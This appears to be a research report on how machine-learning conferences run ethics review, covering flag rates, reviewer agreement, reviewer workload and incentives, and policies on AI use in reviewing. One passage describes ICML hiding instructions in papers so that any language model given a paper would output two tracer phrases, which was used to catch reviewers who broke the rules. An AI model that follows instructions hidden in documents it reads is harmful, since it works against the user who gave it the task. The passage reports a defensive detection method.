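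The 2021 ethics chairs listed the problems they met most often. Some authors used datasets, such as Tiny Images, that the creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others built face or voice generators without discussing how people might use them to deceive. Some described ways to attack a system in public use without first warning its operator. Many papers left out how the annotators worked or where the data came from.

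The ACL 2024 ethics committee mostly dealt with the building of text collections, attacks on large language models, and models whose predictions could seriously affect people's lives. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), an unofficial forum account, reports that the ICLR organisers named the legality of data as the biggest concern, with 38 flagged cases.

Many ethics flags do not lead to a confirmed problem. In the 2022 datasets track, ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of 81 flagged papers. They rated two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. In the main track, 115 flags had no stated subject, and the organisers read those papers and found no apparent problem in 103. Luccioni and colleagues note that the form had no space for technical reviewers to explain their flags, which made it hard for ethics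 reviewers to identify the concern.

The 2021 figures are similar. When two ethics reviewers looked at a paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35 per cent of cases, and they disagreed in about a quarter. An ethics flag is therefore weak evidence that a paper has a problem. The lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a paper has no problem, since the organisers found further cases by searching for keywords.

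### The "current norms" test

ACL Rolling Review asks its ethics reviewers to look for issues that pose "an increased risk of harm outside the current norms" of research on language processing. A paper can carry some risk and still pass if the field already accepts that kind of risk.

To justify an ethics review under the guidelines, a reviewer needs a specific concern, for example that the authors exploited annotators or exposed them to traumatic material without safeguards. Using data about people or hiring annotators is not enough. Neither is a sensitive topic such as misinformation, or a high-stakes field such as medicine or law, if the authors followed the regulations and described their precautions.

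Under the guidelines, technical reviewers also handle some clear problems themselves. A reviewer who finds that authors lacked proper consent or broke a dataset's copyright terms should normally raise it in the ordinary review, because nobody else needs to look for a problem that has already been found. Suppose the mood-reading team from the earlier example had sent its paper to a language conference and admitted that the call-centre workers never agreed to the recordings. A reviewer could demand an explanation without involving an ethics reviewer. This is quick, but a technical reviewer must then judge whether the team's answer is good enough.

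The test lets authors find out in advance what reviewers will object to. It also limits the number of flags, which, according to the guidelines, can burden reviewers and delay valuable research.

The drawback is that it protects harmful practices that the whole field shares, as NAACL's ethics chairs found in 2021. They thought the field should move away from collecting ever more text from websites, but it had not agreed on a better way to get data. In their recommendations, they distinguished between teams that reused an existing collection without passing it on and teams that collected new material to distribute it. This compromise was fair to authors who had followed common practice, but it left most of that practice in place.

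ACL tells ethics reviewers to describe each problem in terms of its code of ethics, not the laws of any one country. The code requires respect for privacy whether or not most researchers show it, so a reviewer could cite it when objecting to a common practice. But in the same instructions, ACL defines a substantial issue by the field's current norms, and tells reviewers who can't link a concern to the code to consider whether the community agrees that it is a concern. The authors could therefore cite those norms in reply.

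### Making acceptance conditional

When a conference accepts a paper conditionally, someone has to check the revised version before the publication deadline. At NAACL 2021, the program chairs checked the main-track papers, and the ethics chairs checked the industry and software demonstration papers. The ethics chairs offered to read drafts early and warned that a paper would drop out of the programme if it did not meet its conditions in time.

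Many of the conditions for acceptance concerned the text. Some of the seven papers conditionally accepted at NeurIPS 2020 needed thoroughly revised impact statements, and others needed problematic datasets removed. NAACL's program chairs wanted authors to discuss whether their data collection had complied with the websites' terms of service. In 2021, NeurIPS ethics reviewers sometimes asked for more, such as new experiments, a different dataset or limits on who could obtain the code.

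Authors nearly always comply with the conditions set for acceptance. In 2021, NeurIPS eventually accepted all eight of its conditionally accepted papers. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, six conditionally accepted papers got into that conference and one paper was rejected. The ethics chairs had recommended 15 for conditional acceptance and four for rejection. The program chairs did not necessarily overrule them, because some of the papers may have failed on scientific grounds. The ethics chairs said they did not know how many had.

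Full compliance can mean that the conferences had real leverage or that they asked for little. NeurIPS did not publish the conditions for its eight papers, so outsiders can't tell which. Nishi and colleagues followed papers from one submission to the next because, they note, studies of a single review cycle do not show whether ethics reviews shape the research itself.

Some conferences ask for changes without checking that they are made. EMNLP 2022 attached conditions to 15 papers and accepted another 29 with specific comments on ethics but no later check. ACL's 2021 conference used standard wording for 110 of its 195 ethics reviews because the same few problems kept coming up. Standard wording works when a paper lacks a statement about annotators' pay, which the authors can add in a sentence, but it is unlikely to help with an unusual risk.

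### Outright rejections

The program chairs and ethics chairs at NeurIPS 2021 rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. They agreed on what the authors would have to do for it to be accepted, but concluded that the authors couldn't realistically do it before the final version was due. Timing mattered as much as the severity of the problem, since with another six months the paper might have become a ninth conditional acceptance. That year's datasets track, which joined the ethics process late, had ten flagged papers and rejected one, partly for ethical reasons.

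Sources disagree about whether NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone in 2020. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes a confusing conflict between the call for papers, which allowed such rejections, and the author FAQ from NeurIPS (2020), which ruled out rejection over the impact statement alone. The two can be reconciled, because the FAQ was about the quality of the impact statement and the call was about the paper's methods, data and applications. NeurIPS did reject four papers for ethical reasons, which fits this reading. But authors had some reason to be confused, because a poor statement could still delay acceptance until they rewrote it.

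ACL conferences have also rejected papers on ethical grounds. EMNLP 2020 rejected six of the 15 papers it examined for ethical concerns, by far the largest share on record. It有 brought in ethics chairs only after ordinary reviewing was over. ACL 2025 rejected ten of 154. These totals may include papers that also had scientific faults, because ACL asks chairs to count them. ACL 2021 recorded no ethical rejections, though its ethics reviewers had recommended two. Both papers had already been rejected on technical grounds by the time the ethics process finished.

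Unusually, ACL 2024 published what happened after the ethics reviews. Under ACL Rolling Review, authors receive their reviews before deciding whether to commit a paper to a particular conference.

| Ethics finding, ACL 2024 | Papers | Committed to ACL | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor issues | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Major issues | 26 | 7 | 3 |
| Recommended for rejection | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Authors whose papers had major issues were much less likely to go ahead than those whose papers had minor ones, at 27 per cent against 79 per cent. The ethics review may have put them off, but they could also see their technical reviews, and ACL does not say how those compared. Nor does it say what happened to the other 19 papers with major issues. Their authors may have submitted them to a later conference, with or without fixing the problem.

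A finding of major ethical issues did not oblige ACL's organisers to reject a paper. They accepted the three papers with such findings based on the authors' replies and the recommendations of senior area chairs. The ethics chairs could only repeat their concerns in their feedback to the authors.

### Why the organisers call it educational

The people who run these reviews mostly do not want them to enforce anything. The 2021 NeurIPS chairs called ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive" at that early stage and said they did not want to police submissions. NAACL's ethics chairs said they aimed to teach and thought a punitive process would be counterproductive.

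Conference organizers had several reasons for leniency. Many authors were meeting these questions for the first time. NAACL's chairs thought it made no sense to sort papers into wholly ethical and wholly unethical ones, and they knew they would never catch every problem. Luccioni and colleagues were concerned about fairness between countries, whose laws differ and whose researchers don't all have access to an IRB. They preferred to build shared norms before imposing penalties. The figures on empty flags and disagreement also support leniency. If two ethics reviewers often can't agree that a paper has a problem, a rejection depends too much on who reviewed it.

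NAACL's program chairs were more sceptical after the same experience. They valued ethics review but found it very difficult to do well, and they objected to making ethical decisions at the last minute. They thought that a conference's program committee is not the best group to ensure that research meets ethical standards, and that as much of the review as possible should happen before authors submit a paper.

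It is harder to establish whether the education works. NeurIPS authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews in 2021, or 31 per cent. Some authors had nothing to answer because the ethics reviewer had found no problem, and others had probably withdrawn their papers. The chairs say that some authors made significant improvements but do not say how many. Chen and Lakkaraju wrote that authors whose papers were rejected for gross violations had received substantial guidance, with references, and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

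### Did the flags themselves cost papers their place?

Ethical rejections explain little of the lower acceptance rate for flagged papers at NeurIPS in 2021. The conference accepted 16 per cent of them, compared with 25.6 per cent of all submissions. At the general rate, it would have accepted about 68 of the 265 flagged papers instead of about 42. Ethical rejection accounts for only one of the roughly 25 fewer acceptances.

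The most likely explanation for most of the rest is that weak papers were flagged and rejected for the same faults. The organisers found that some reviewers had flagged papers they simply disliked, for instance because the results were badly presented. Others flagged suspected plagiarism, which would have counted heavily against a paper even without an ethics review.

Withdrawals explain at most part of the gap in acceptance rates between flagged papers and all submissions. Authors withdrew 29 per cent of flagged papers and 20 per cent of all submissions. Among the papers that stayed in, the acceptance rate was about 22.5 per cent for flagged papers and 32 per cent overall. Some authors may also have withdrawn because of the flag, which they could see while writing their responses.

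The figures don't prove that flags left a paper's chances of acceptance unharmed, either. A reviewer who worries about a paper's ethics may give it a lower score without saying why, and an area chair with two equally good papers may prefer the one that needs no further discussion. Measuring such an effect would require comparing flagged and unflagged papers that had the same scores before anyone raised the ethical concern. NeurIPS could have come closer to this comparison in 2021, when it sent 882 papers to two separate committees, but the committees flagged only a few dozen of them, too few to reveal anything but a very large effect on acceptance.

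## Experiments on whether reviewers notice ethical problems

A conference doesn't know which ethical problems its reviewers missed, but it can estimate how many by giving the same papers to two groups that have no contact and comparing their flags. If reviewers notice most problems, the two groups should flag mostly the same papers. NeurIPS made this comparison for 882 papers in 2021. One group flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

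### The duplicate-committee experiment

The program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), designed the experiment to measure how much a paper's acceptance depends on which reviewers it gets. The comparison of ethics flags was a by-product. They describe the design in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They picked 10 per cent of submissions at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split each paper's reviewers and area chairs at random into two committees, which reviewed separate copies of the paper. The committees did not know about the experiment.

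The 2021 review form required reviewers to answer yes or no on whether the paper should go to ethics review, so those who did not flag a paper had answered "no" rather than skipped the question.

| | Duplicate flagged | Duplicate not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original flagged | 3 | 20 |
| Original not flagged | 19 | 840 |

The estimates that follow are new calculations from these counts, not NeurIPS's own figures.

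If both groups had flagged papers at random, they would have had about 0.6 papers in common on average (23 × 22 / 882), and three or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The reviewers were therefore probably responding to something in the papers.

The two committees' agreement was still weak. They gave the same answer on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6 per cent, but in nearly all of those cases they agreed that a paper needed no ethics review. Two committees flagging papers at random at the same rates would have agreed on 95.0 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement. Here it is (95.6 − 95.0) / (100 − 95.0), or about 0.11 using unrounded figures, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

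Reviewers on the same committee seldom flagged the same paper either. Of the 9,122 submissions that year, only eight had flags from more than one reviewer. If three reviewers had each flagged 1 per cent of papers independently, about three papers would have had more than one flag. The count was low partly because a single flag was enough to get an ethics review, so a second added little. But Nishi and colleagues, who read the full review histories of 25 flagged ICLR papers, also found that in most of them only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters.

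### How many papers did both committees miss?

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a pond, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch 23 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 22 fish, and three have marks. If the same fraction of all the fish in the pond have marks, the pond holds about 169 fish (23 × 22 / 3).

Applied to the NeurIPS flags, it gives about 169 papers worth flagging among the 882. Each committee would have flagged 13 or 14 per cent of them. Together they would have flagged 42, about a quarter, and missed the other 127.

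The estimate implies that almost one submission in five deserved an ethics review, which seems too many. Mistaken flags probably inflated it. For example, a reviewer might flag a paper because its results are badly presented, which isn't an ethical problem. Another committee is unlikely to make the same mistake about the same paper, so these flags lengthen both committees' lists without adding to the overlap. This raises the formula's estimate of how many papers with ethical problems both committees missed.

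The ethics reviews give some idea of the size of the error. Among flagged papers that had two ethics reviews, both reviewers found no issue in about 35 per cent, and at least one found no issue in 61 per cent. The table applies those rates to the two lists and assumes that the three papers on both lists had real problems.

| Share of flags that were mistaken | Papers worth flagging | Share that each committee caught |
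| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 169 | 13 to 14 per cent |
| 35 per cent | 71 | about 20 per cent |
| 61 per cent | 26 | about a third |

Even on the harshest view of the flags, each committee missed about two-thirds of the papers it should have caught.

Obvious cases bias the estimate in the other direction. Capture-recapture assumes that every problem is equally easy to catch, but a paper on tracking people by their faces is easier to flag than one with an unclear consent procedure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers have a problem, and that each committee flags 80 per cent of the 10 obvious cases and 5 per cent of the 90 subtle ones. Each committee would flag 12 or 13 papers, and both would flag the same six or seven, nearly all of them obvious. The formula would then give a total of about 24 papers instead of 100, so each committee would seem to have caught about half the problems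 instead of an eighth.

It is hard to say which bias was larger at NeurIPS, and an overlap of three is too small to support a precise figure. The estimate would have been 506 with one shared paper and 84 with six. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the estimate could be as low as 58 or higher than 800. The experiment is decent evidence that a committee misses most of the papers another committee might reasonably flag, but it can't reliably show how many such papers there are.

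Repeating the experiment now would be much more informative. Nishi and colleagues counted 1,100 flagged submissions at ICLR in 2026, up from 107 in 2022. If ICLR assigned a tenth of its papers to two sets of committees, each set would flag about 110 papers. At the 2021 rate of overlap, both sets would flag about 15 of the same papers.

### Noticing a problem without flagging it

Reviewers may have noticed more ethical problems than they flagged. Besides the yes-or-no question, the 2021 form had an optional space for describing ethical issues and a required question about limitations and negative effects on society. A reviewer could describe missing consent in either place and still decide that the paper did not need an ethics specialist.

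Both committees might notice that the paper on the team's mood-reading model for call centres doesn't mention the workers' consent. If one flagged the paper and the other asked the authors about consent in an ordinary review, the experiment would record a disagreement even though both had noticed the same problem. NeurIPS itself blamed much of the inconsistency on uncertainty about which papers to flag, which is easier to fix than a failure to notice ethical problems.

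A researcher could help to separate the two explanations by looking for ethical concerns in the text of reviews that carried no flag. Both sets of reviews are public for every duplicated paper that NeurIPS accepted, though these papers are a biased sample because flagged papers were less likely to be accepted.

### Whether ethics reviewers agree with each other

Each flagged paper at NeurIPS 2021 was meant to have two ethics reviewers, and 202 papers got both. At least one reviewer found no ethical issue in 61 per cent of these papers, and in 42 per cent of those cases the other disagreed. The two reviewers therefore split on about 26 per cent of the 202 papers, and both found no issue in 35 per cent. In the remaining 39 per cent, presumably both saw an issue.

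The ethics reviewers therefore agreed on about 74 per cent of papers. Each saw an issue roughly half the time, so chance alone would produce about 50 per cent agreement. This gives a kappa of about 0.49, which this report again calculated from NeurIPS's percentages. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but two ethics reviewers still gave opposite answers on about one paper in four.

The two reviewers agreed less on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. They split on about 35 per cent of papers, for a kappa of about 0.23. That figure is doubtful, however, because some reviewers seem to have misread the question. In 82 per cent of papers, at least one reviewer ticked a box saying that the authors had not acknowledged the issue, but at most 65 per cent of papers had a reviewer who saw any issue. So in at least 17 per cent of papers, a reviewer reported an unacknowledged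 issue although both had said there was none. These reviewers may have meant only that the authors hadn't discussed ethics.

### Is noticing the weaker link?

The kappa was 0.11 for flagging and 0.49 for judging, which suggests that noticing problems is much less reliable than judging them. But kappas are hard to compare when one group is looking for something rare and the other for something common.

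Suppose two judges each mark 70 per cent of the papers that have a problem and wrongly mark 4 per cent of those that don't. If half of the papers have a problem, their kappa is 0.47. If only 2 per cent do, it falls to 0.17, even though the judges are just as accurate, because wrong marks on the many harmless papers now outnumber the correct marks. Technical reviewers were in the second situation, since each group of committees flagged about 2.6 per cent of papers. Ethics reviewers, by contrast, saw only papers that someone had already picked out.

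The odds ratio is less sensitive to this difference. The odds that one committee flagged a paper were about 6.6 times as high if the other had flagged it, and the odds that one ethics reviewer saw an issue were about 8.4 times as high if the other did. With an overlap of three papers, the difference between these ratios isn't meaningful. Agreement was also easier for the ethics reviewers, who often knew which subject had worried the technical reviewer and took part in the discussion of the paper, where they might have influenced each other.

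In the 2021 figures, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it 13 per cent of the time. When one ethics reviewer saw an issue, the other saw it about 75 per cent of the time. This gap suggests that more papers are missed when reviewers first have to notice a problem, because that task is harder, but it doesn't show that technical reviewers are less consistent judges than ethics reviewers. A split between ethics reviewers also leaves the area chair with two written opinions to weigh, whereas a paper that nobody flags usually gets no ethics review.

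### Agreement on technical merit

The same experiment gives a benchmark from the reviewers' own field: the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would produce 35.1 per cent disagreement, so kappa was about 0.34. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. The NeurIPS program chairs got a similar result in 2014, when the conference was much smaller.

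Acceptance is far more common than an ethics flag, so this comparison has the same weakness as the last one. The papers that committees recommended for a talk or other special attention are a better comparison. One set of committees chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three, which gives a kappa of about 0.08. Reviewers and chairs were thus about as inconsistent in picking the best papers as in picking those that needed an ethics review.

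Some of the disagreement over merit was a matter of taste. After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs and senior area chairs of papers with split decisions what had happened, and in 48 per cent of the answers they called the paper borderline. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. The conference judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them. Since reviewers can overlook a wrong proof in their own subject, it is not surprising that they also overlook ethical problems such as a missing consent form.

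### One detection in 79 reviews

In another experiment, researchers inserted a serious error into a paper to test whether reviewers would notice it. Only one of 79 human reviews at a major machine learning conference did. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* summarises this result, and the original account is in the extended version of Nihar Shah's survey *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review*.

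Shah described the design in slides for *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), an evening session at NeurIPS. The researchers wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers could not have missed them by skipping an appendix. The program chairs cooperated, an IRB approved the study in advance, and the reviews came from the conference's actual review process sometime between 2022 and 2024.

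Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reported on a talk in which Shah grouped the reviews by how the reviewer responded to the faulty part. In 54 reviews the reviewer did not comment on it, in 19 the reviewer thought it was sound, and in one the reviewer called it "really fishy". These add up to 74, not 79, so at least one of the numbers is wrong or incomplete. If the proportions are roughly right, most reviewers said nothing about the faulty part, and a substantial minority approved it.

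One in 79 is 1.3 per cent, and if the reviews were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. How far the result applies to other papers is more uncertain. All 79 reviews were of versions of a single paper, with only three errors across the versions, and Shah listed generalisability as an important limitation. Another paper, or more obvious errors, might have given a very different rate.

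None of the planted errors was ethical, so the study bears on ethics review only by analogy. Ethical problems should be easier to catch in that the review form asks about them explicitly, but two other differences should make them harder to catch. The reviewers in Shah's experiment were looking at a central claim in their own field, which they had agreed to check, whereas a consent procedure may take up one sentence of a paper. Reviewers also answer the ethics question alongside many others, and *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people who judge several criteria at once judge each of them less well.

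Conferences can't solve this by relying on the most confident reviewers. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Shah found no correlation between reviewers' self-reported confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews.

### Mistaken flags and keyword searches

Conference organisers have tried to correct both mistaken and missing ethics flags by hand. Mistaken flags are easier to find because ethics reviewers read the flagged papers, but this takes up reviewing time. In 2021, about 143 of the 452 ethics reviews, or nearly a third, went to papers in which both ethics reviewers found no problems. In 2022, technical reviewers told Luccioni and colleagues, the ethics chairs that year, that they needed clearer instructions and examples of when to use the flag.

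Papers with ethical problems that reviewers miss are harder to find than those they flag. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), a guide for conference organisers, says that ordinary reviewers will fail to flag some papers that need an ethics review, since they may lack the qualifications or not want to spend the time.

Late in the 2021 review, the NeurIPS program chairs searched all submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. The chairs recommended that future organisers search earlier and systematically. In 2022, the ethics chairs searched again for terms such as "facial recognition" and gave authors and reviewers a list of withdrawn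 datasets.

Searching for a dataset's name works well because authors normally name their data, and a match is a fairly reliable sign that someone needs to look at the paper. A word like "surveillance" identifies only a topic, so someone still has to read the paper, which might well be about protecting people from surveillance. NeurIPS did not publish the number of missed papers in either year, and that number would have covered only the problems the chairs thought to search for.

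A keyword search also can't find what a paper leaves out. The mood-reading team's paper would match a search for voice data, but if it never mentioned consent, no keyword would reveal that the team hadn't obtained it. Omissions are hard for more advanced software to detect too. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and the seven that no AI system caught were all omissions.

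NeurIPS could have better estimated what reviewers miss by asking ethics reviewers to read a random sample of 100 of the 840 papers that neither committee flagged. If every flag in the experiment was correct, about 15 of those 100 papers would have deserved one. If 35 per cent of the flags were mistaken, about five would have. With two ethics reviews per paper, the sample would have increased that year's ethics reviewing by less than half.

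## Reviewers' time, rewards and expertise

Reading a random sample of unflagged papers would take more ethics reviewers, and conferences already have very few. In 2026, ICML had 56 for 24,661 submissions. It relied on its 17,886 technical reviewers to notice ethical problems first, but they had little time and no particular reward for doing so.

### How much each person has to read

Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICML grew faster, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ICML's main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews in 2026, or about five each, in four weeks and on top of their ordinary jobs. Each area chair oversaw about 14 papers.

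NeurIPS had 20,518 reviewers in 2025, nearly one for every submission. The program chairs wrote that recruiting on this scale makes papers more likely to go to inexperienced people, and that more of their area chairs than before were new to the job. They also saw signs of fatigue, with some reviewers raising their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors while staying silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair. A concern about consent or data rights often takes a few rounds of questions to settle, so a tired reviewer may well drop it.

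### How many ethics reviewers would be enough?

ACL recommends that conference organisers plan for a full ethics review of 5 per cent of submissions, with one review per paper and an average of 2.5 papers per ethics reviewer. At those rates, ICML, which had 24,661 submissions in 2026, would have had 1,233 papers to review and would have needed about 490 ethics reviewers, about nine times as many as it had.

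But the same guidance gives a formula that produces a much lower figure. By that formula, between 0.02*X*/2.5 and 0.03*X*/2.5 ethics reviewers should be enough for *X* submissions, which means about 200 to 300 for ICML.

| Share of ICML's 2026 submissions needing an ethics review | Papers | Ethics reviewers at 2.5 papers each | Ethics reviewers at 5 papers each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 per cent | 493 | 197 | 99 |
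| 3 per cent | 740 | 296 | 148 |
| 4 per cent | 986 | 395 | 197 |
| 5 per cent | 1,233 | 493 | 247 |

The formula assumes that 2 to 3 per cent of papers need an ethics review, but ACL puts the share at past conferences at about 4 per cent. At that rate, a conference that recruited by the formula would have to give each ethics reviewer 3.3 to 5 papers on average. ACL tells its ethics chairs to assign each reviewer no more than two to four.

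ICML's 56 ethics reviewers in 2026 were too few for every row of the table. At five papers each, they could cover 280 papers, or 1.1 per cent of submissions. That may have been enough if technical reviewers flagged few papers or the organisers screened out most of the flags, as ICLR's did in 2023. NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers for 9,122 submissions in 2021, or one for every 87 papers, compared with one for every 440 at ICML.

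Ethics reviews also take longer than organisers had hoped. In 2021 NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read papers in full, and expected them to find the relevant passages through the authors' checklists. But the reviewers could seldom tell whether the authors had thought about a problem without reading the whole paper, which was a burden in the short time they had.

The timetable can make this worse. In 2026, NeurIPS set aside two weeks for most of its ethics reviews, and ICML took up the first. An ethics reviewer who attended ICML and had accepted the maximum of five papers would have had about one working day per paper after getting home. NeurIPS also asked for volunteers for an emergency period from July 22 to August 13, when a request could arrive on any day.

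Sorting the flags takes work. At ACL Rolling Review, every flag sends an email to all the ethics chairs, who copy the papers into a shared spreadsheet, remove duplicates and watch for reviewers who withdraw a flag they ticked by accident. ACL recommends setting aside at least two to three weeks for the ethics review, with a strict cut-off for new flags. The cut-off protects ethics reviewers from late requests, but a problem that emerges during the discussion with the authors may come too late to be flagged.

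### What reviewers stand to gain or lose

Many reviewers are no longer volunteers. For each paper submitted in 2025, NeurIPS required the authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, and ICML had a similar system in 2026. This provides enough reviewers, but some of them review only because they want to publish.

NeurIPS therefore introduced two penalties in 2025, described in *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025* (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The first is for lateness. Reviewers who have not finished their assigned reviews cannot see the reviews of their own papers, and neither can their co-authors. They can lose up to the first five days of the response period. The second is for gross negligence, such as submitting a placeholder instead of a review. The area chair flags the review, and the conference tells the reviewer to fix it. The program chairs can reject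 the reviewer's own papers if they confirm that serious problems remain. NeurIPS reported 11 such cases that year.

Neither penalty concerns ethics. An area chair could perhaps treat a thoughtless answer to the ethics question as a sign of a poor review, but Koniusz and colleagues do not ask for this. A reviewer who writes two careful pages on the experiments and overlooks an obvious lack of consent has met every requirement. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics has severe penalties for people who break it, including revoked publications and bans from reviewing, but it doesn't treat missing someone else's breach as an offence.

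ICML also rewards good reviewers. In 2026 a quarter of its reviewers received a Gold award and another quarter a Silver one, and top reviewers got free registration. Area chairs also rated reviews from 0 to 6. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reproduces the scale, which mentions insight, helpfulness and responsiveness to authors, but not ethics. A reviewer who discovered a serious ethical problem might still earn the top rating, which is for reviews that substantially improve the paper or bring "a unique piece of information" that is crucial for the decision. But reviewers would get no credit for an equally careful check that found no problem.

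The ratings also favour longer reviews, and ticking the ethics box doesn't make a review longer. At ICML, an extra 1,000 characters went with a rating about 0.2 points higher on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Better reviews may simply be longer, but in an experiment at NeurIPS in 2022, Goldberg and others padded reviews without adding anything useful, and evaluators rated the padded versions higher.

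ICML's form also makes it slightly easier to pass over ethics than to raise it. Reviewers who think the authors have adequately discussed limitations and possible harm to society can "simply enter 'yes'", while those who disagree must suggest improvements. All reviewers must tick a box to confirm that they followed the conference's rules on AI use, but they can leave the ethics flag blank, so a blank flag doesn't show whether they considered ethics.

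The incentive model earlier in the report implies that credit changes behaviour only if the organisers can tell whether a reviewer examined the ethics properly or just ticked a box. None of these schemes checks this. Conferences could do so with little extra work by asking ethics reviewers to rate the flags they receive and counting the good ones towards reviewer awards. That would encourage useful flags and discourage empty ones, but it wouldn't reward careful reviewers whose assigned papers had no problems.

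### What happened when ICML policed its reviewers

ICML's rules on AI use are the best evidence of how reviewers respond to a rule that the organisers take seriously. In 2026 the conference had two policies. One banned language models altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper, research related work and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

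The organisers combined these policies with a randomised trial. Authors insisted on the ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers. The organisers picked 10 per cent of the other 16,877 at random and moved them under the ban too, then compared these 1,686 papers with the 15,191 that stayed under the looser policy.

| Outcome | Moved under the ban | Limited AI use allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 27.0 per cent | 26.5 per cent |
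| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or confidence. In a second comparison, the organisers randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one policy or the other. The two groups gave nearly identical scores to the 940 papers that had reviewers from both.

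The trial did not compare ethics flags, so it can't show whether AI use makes reviewers more or less likely to notice an ethical problem. ICML could probably still find out, because its review forms record the flags. If reviewers flagged about 4 per cent of the papers, a trial of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, but it would miss a much smaller one.

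The near-zero effects are also hard to interpret because many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5 per cent) admitted using a language model. Under the looser policy, 155 of 425 (36.5 per cent) admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The true rates may be higher. Only 1,486 reviewers and chairs completed the survey, holders of the Gold award were overrepresented, and the organisers had excluded everyone they had already caught. Software that detects AI-written text, which can make mistakes, classified only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as written by a human.

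Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use of a model commonly blamed their workload, lack of time or uncertainty about what was acceptable. Some said that the model had influenced their judgement. The same pressures probably affect the ethics question. A reviewer too busy to assess the experiments unaided is unlikely to spend another 15 minutes on annotators' pay. NeurIPS reviewers have also been unsure which ethical concerns to flag.

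ICML did punish some of the rule-breakers. It had inserted hidden instructions in the papers under the ban, so that any language model given a paper would include two particular phrases in its output. Both phrases turned up in about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 53,000 reviews. The organisers identified 398 offenders who were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and rejected 497 of their papers. So conferences will punish reviewers heavily when they can prove an offence, but the survey suggests that most offenders escaped. A rule that reviewers must think about ethics would be far harder to police, because hidden instructions can't show whether a reviewer has done so.

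### Could AI tools do some of the screening?

If reviewers are short of time, software might read every paper and flag those that need an ethics reviewer. Most work on this idea concerns research proposals. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) summarises suggestions that language models could check ethics applications for missing details, compare them with regulations and past decisions, and draft a preliminary risk assessment. Several of the studies it cites add that people still have to oversee the result. *EthicAlly* (2025) presents a prototype assistant for research ethics in the social sciences and humanities. An ethics application is easier to screen than a conference paper because applicants have to describe consent, risks and data handling, and an empty field is easy to find.

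A small bachelor's thesis project came closer to conference review. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers*, Wielinga (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash fill in the NeurIPS checklist for about 80 accepted papers and compared its answers with those of five human annotators. The model did well on questions about experiments and proofs, but was only about 65 per cent accurate on whether a paper discussed its broader impacts and 47 per cent on licences for existing data and code. It often answered "no" on broader impacts because the paper had no section with that title, although the text discussed them elsewhere.

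These numbers are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do. Wielinga chose the model partly because it was free, and could not give it the supplementary files in which authors put some of the answers. The human annotators also agreed less with one another on the subjective questions, so some of the model's "errors" may be reasonable readings. More importantly, the checklist task only tests whether the authors discussed an issue, not whether the research is harmful or whether they left out something important.

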